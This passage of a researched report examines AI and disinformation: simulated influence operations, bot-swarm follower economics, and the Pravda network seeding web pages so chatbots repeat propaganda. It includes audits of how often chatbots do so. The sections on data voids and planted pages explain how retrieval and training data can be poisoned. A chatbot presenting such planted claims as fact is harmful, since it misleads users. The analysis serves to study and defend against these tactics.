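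By contrast, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation, found that simulated civilians reshared little of the material aimed at them, even though their opinions shifted. It set 1,000 operators to work on 10,000 civilians, with one additional run using ten times as many of each, and compared every main run with an identical one that had no operators. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account, and their opinions moved in the intended direction on all three subjects: trust in Russia, support for eating insects and distrust of public institutions.

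The opinion changes are hard to interpret because the researchers wrote the rule that decided when a post changed a civilian's mind. Olejnik and colleagues say that they do not estimate real persuasion. Together, the two simulations show that the amount of resharing depends heavily on how researchers design the users and the feed.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested how well models imitate people on this point. Emilio Ferrara also worked on the 50-agent simulation. The three researchers gave models a profile of each of the 1,571 people in three surveys from the United States and South Korea, and asked the models to answer as that person would. One question was whether vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

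| Survey topic | Correlation between belief and sharing, people | Same correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

In the models' answers, people shared what they believed and little else. The models also made almost no use of information about participants' friends and discussion partners, even though it helped predict the real answers. People in conspiracy networks reshare partly to belong and mostly address one another, so these errors may make a simulated QAnon follower a poor guide to a real one.

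### Real followers

When fake accounts reshare one another's posts, a reshare adds real viewers only if real people follow the account or the platform recommends the post more widely because of it. The dispute over swarms is largely about whether AI makes it easier to gain real followers or trigger those recommendations.

In *Disinformation with LLMs*, an Interconnects post that loosely replies to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, Nathan Lambert argues that distribution is changing. He accepts that reaching people has often been harder than creating content. But he argues that platforms control distribution partly by filtering text, and that models could change the balance between what operators produce and what platforms remove. He expects smaller platforms that rely on such filters to suffer most and companies such as Meta to cope, since they also check accounts and behaviour. This is a narrower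 claim than that AI makes distribution easy everywhere.

Schroeder and colleagues add that agents can work around the clock to build a following. This matters more for costs, since much of the work of maintaining an account is reading and replying.

If a fake account averages 150 followers over its life, as in the earlier example, a thousand such accounts would have 150,000 between them. At 15 minutes of attention per account, running them would take people 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time shifts. AI agents could do the same work for very little money, so on these assumptions AI would lower the cost of reach. But the example assumes that the thousandth account attracts followers as easily as the first. In a single conspiracy community, the accounts would compete for the same people, and many of the 150,000 followers would be the same users counted more than once.

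Evidence from exposed operations mostly supports the sceptics. Most campaigns that relied on fake accounts attracted few real followers, though Shadow Play may be an exception. None of these cases is a full test of a swarm, and a successful swarm might not have been caught.

The fake video about James Talarico illustrates the difference one established account can make. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that 15 bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan, and it doesn't establish whether the bots helped the larger account's owner notice the video. But if each bot had 150 followers, the 15 together would have had 2,250, about 1% of the larger account's following.

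Swarms could even make established accounts more valuable. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts flood a platform, users and ranking systems will rely more on follower counts, verification marks and fame. It would then be harder for new fake accounts to get noticed, and operators would depend more on the few people who already have an audience.

### Profiling and targeting

An operator with few followers could try to choose its audience more carefully. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that gathers data to profile individuals, uses AI to write messages suited to each one, and delivers them through fake accounts. If it works as described, it combines the research, writing and posting that a troll farm divides among its staff.

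Company documents may describe what a firm hopes to sell as well as what it has done, so they don't show on their own that the system reached or persuaded anyone. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reported no compelling evidence of such a campaign. This doesn't rule one out, since personal messages leave fewer public traces than mass posting.

Tailoring text to its audience added little to persuasion in the large British experiment. Targeting could matter more for reach, because a small group of supersharers does much of the sharing.

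Yet finding such people hardly requires AI. They post in public dozens of times a day, and Storm-1516 already works through influencers. It is harder to get them to choose one story over everything else they could share. A model might write a more appealing pitch, as the data-centre campaign's operators evidently hoped when they wrote to a YouTuber, but the GoLaxy documents don't establish how often that succeeds.

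### Planted stories in chatbots' answers

A chatbot can bring a story to people who follow none of the accounts that spread it. The Talarico video had more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found in tests that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation almost 24 hours after the video appeared. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, cited sources that didn't mention the matter.

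Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that AI has become a distribution method as well as a writing tool. She attributes the episode to a "data void", a subject on which little reliable information exists. Reporters had not yet examined the accusation, so the chatbots drew mainly on the false version. Brandt adds that the operators may not have been targeting chatbots.

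Some propagandists may be targeting AI models instead of human readers. Maxwell (2025), in *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, reports that Russian propaganda sites have made this shift. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that grew from 150 sites in early 2025 to nearly 300 by 2026, according to Decode39.

### Why text that nobody reads can matter

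Planted text can enter a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train models on text collected from the web, so a model may learn a claim that appears on many pages. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. In both cases, the text can affect an answer even if no person has read it.

The number of pages matters because repetition doesn't tire a machine, and because many copies can look like independent confirmation. NewsGuard tested Claude with a false claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing one river to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites had carried the claim. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages chosen at random from everything on a subject. With 11 planted pages and 1,000 reliable ones, about one answer in ten would draw on a planted page. With the same 11 planted pages and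 only one reliable page, at least nine of the ten pages it reads would be planted.

Real search systems favour reputable sites, so the numbers exaggerate the danger. But they show why the argument that cheap text is the greater threat applies better to chatbots than to people. Extra posts in a feed compete for limited human attention, while extra pages in a data void can make up most of what a chatbot reads.

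### What the audits found

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted stories differ widely. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network and found that the chatbots repeated the narratives about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots a month later, in which only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

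The lower figure also has a weakness, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times across chatbots and locations. If one more question had always produced a false answer, the rate would have risen from 5% to nearly 13%.

Two later audits used newer systems. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites, reports results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not.

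| Audit | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda narratives | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Recent state-backed falsehoods | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a warning |

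GDI's 70% figure includes answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes found no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the audits. In the April 2025 test, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site responded to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study presents this as evidence against deliberate "grooming" of the models. It is good evidence that the network had not influenced chatbots' answers in general, but an operator can benefit from a data void even if it did not mean to reach a chatbot.

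NPR's audit also compared chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, even though NPR counted a search page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see fewer planted stories, while one who reads only the summary may see more.

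### How many people ask

Even a high failure rate reaches few people if hardly anyone asks the question:

**people exposed = people who ask × share of answers that repeat the claim**

The two factors tend not to occur together, because subjects with little reliable coverage are often ones that few people care about, such as the fate of one village. Google objected to NPR's test on similar grounds, calling its questions rare and unlike normal use.

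Breaking news is the exception, because many people may ask before reporters have published anything. That made the Talarico accusation well suited to spreading through chatbots. Brandt thinks they helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but doesn't say how many people saw the false answers. If half of all answers had repeated the claim, 1.7 million people would have had to ask about it to match the video's first-day audience. Those who did ask may have been more attentive than people scrolling past a video, and more inclined to trust the answer.

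Defenders can use the same route, and may need much less text. Morgan Wack, who led the study of the Russian propaganda site, told NPR about research in which adding fact-checking articles to the training data greatly improved models' answers. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, described cases in which the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and a chatbot still found it. Blocking known propaganda sites may do less. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, the sites almost vanished from the results, but Claude's answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though the sample was only 34.

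An established conspiracy theory such as QAnon is a poor candidate for this kind of planting, because journalists and researchers have written about its main claims for years. A new rumour in the same community is a better candidate, but only until someone publishes a reliable account of it.
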